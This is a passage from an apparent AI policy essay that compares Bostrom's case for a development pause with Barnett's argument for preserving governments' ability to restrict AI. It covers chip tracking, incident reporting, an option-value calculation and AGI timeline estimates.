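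These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and Bostrom doesn't claim they settle any particular policy. They also create a problem for his own advice, because he says the leading company is only a few months ahead, but the pause he considers best is often longer than a year. The leader would have to persuade its rivals to stop too, or governments would have to make them.

### Keeping the ability to restrict AI later

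Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to do that before they decide they need it. Barnett also worked on the proposed agreement.

The main reason is that training a model is easier to detect than running it. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which inspectors could find, while running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, other countries can't verify that its developer has deleted every copy. Bostrom wants to study a finished system before deploying it. Barnett's central disagreement is that nobody can be sure of containing a finished system, so governments should stop its creation.

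Governments could also lose control if chips spread to too many places, if researchers learn to train models across many small sites, or if voters and businesses come to depend on continued progress. Some of these changes are much harder to reverse than others. A more efficient training method, for example, can't be withdrawn once it is widely known, while a government can still reduce the influence of AI companies.

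Barnett recommends several steps that fall short of a halt:

- track existing AI chips, and fit new ones with devices that report their location;
- keep the manufacture of advanced chips concentrated in a few places;
- develop ways to check whether a chip is training a model or only running one;
- require developers to report their models' abilities and serious incidents;
- begin exchanging information with China.

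The reasoning is that of buying an option. Let q be the chance that governments later decide they must restrain AI, V the value of succeeding, and c the cost of preparing now. If preparation raises the chance of success from f₀ to f₁, it is worthwhile when

q × (f₁ − f₀) × V > c.

If q is 20%, f₀ is 30% and f₁ is 60% (all invented figures), governments should pay up to 6% of V to prepare. They can agree to prepare even if they disagree about L, because preparation keeps both light and heavy restrictions available.

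Barnett calls the costs relatively small. That seems right for reporting and research, but less so for limiting direct chip sales to small buyers, who would have to rent computing from large companies instead. The powers could also grow, because a government that can locate every advanced chip may use that ability for purposes other than safety, as the James Madison Institute fears with vetting. Independent oversight and a narrow legal purpose would reduce this danger but not remove it.

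### Is there time to compare?

EPA spent ten years preparing its asbestos ban, and AI policy may not have that long. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI will automate its own research ranged from 2028 to 2033, and the earliest is now little more than a year away. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on Where AGI Timelines Go Wrong*, the philosopher said transformative AI was likely a decade away but argued for planning around a broad range of dates. He also warned against carrying on as usual just because the date is unknown.

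A full comparison of the burdens and benefits of all six restrictions could easily finish too late if the earlier dates are right, but a rough one could be done in time. Officials can already judge that incident reporting is far less burdensome than a halt and would help them enforce almost anything stricter, so they have little reason to delay it while they debate the rest. Licensing and pauses need more analysis because they impose larger burdens. Barnett warns that no clear signal will mark the point after which restraint becomes impossible, so governments that wait for the analysis to finish may be too late to impose the heavier restrictions.
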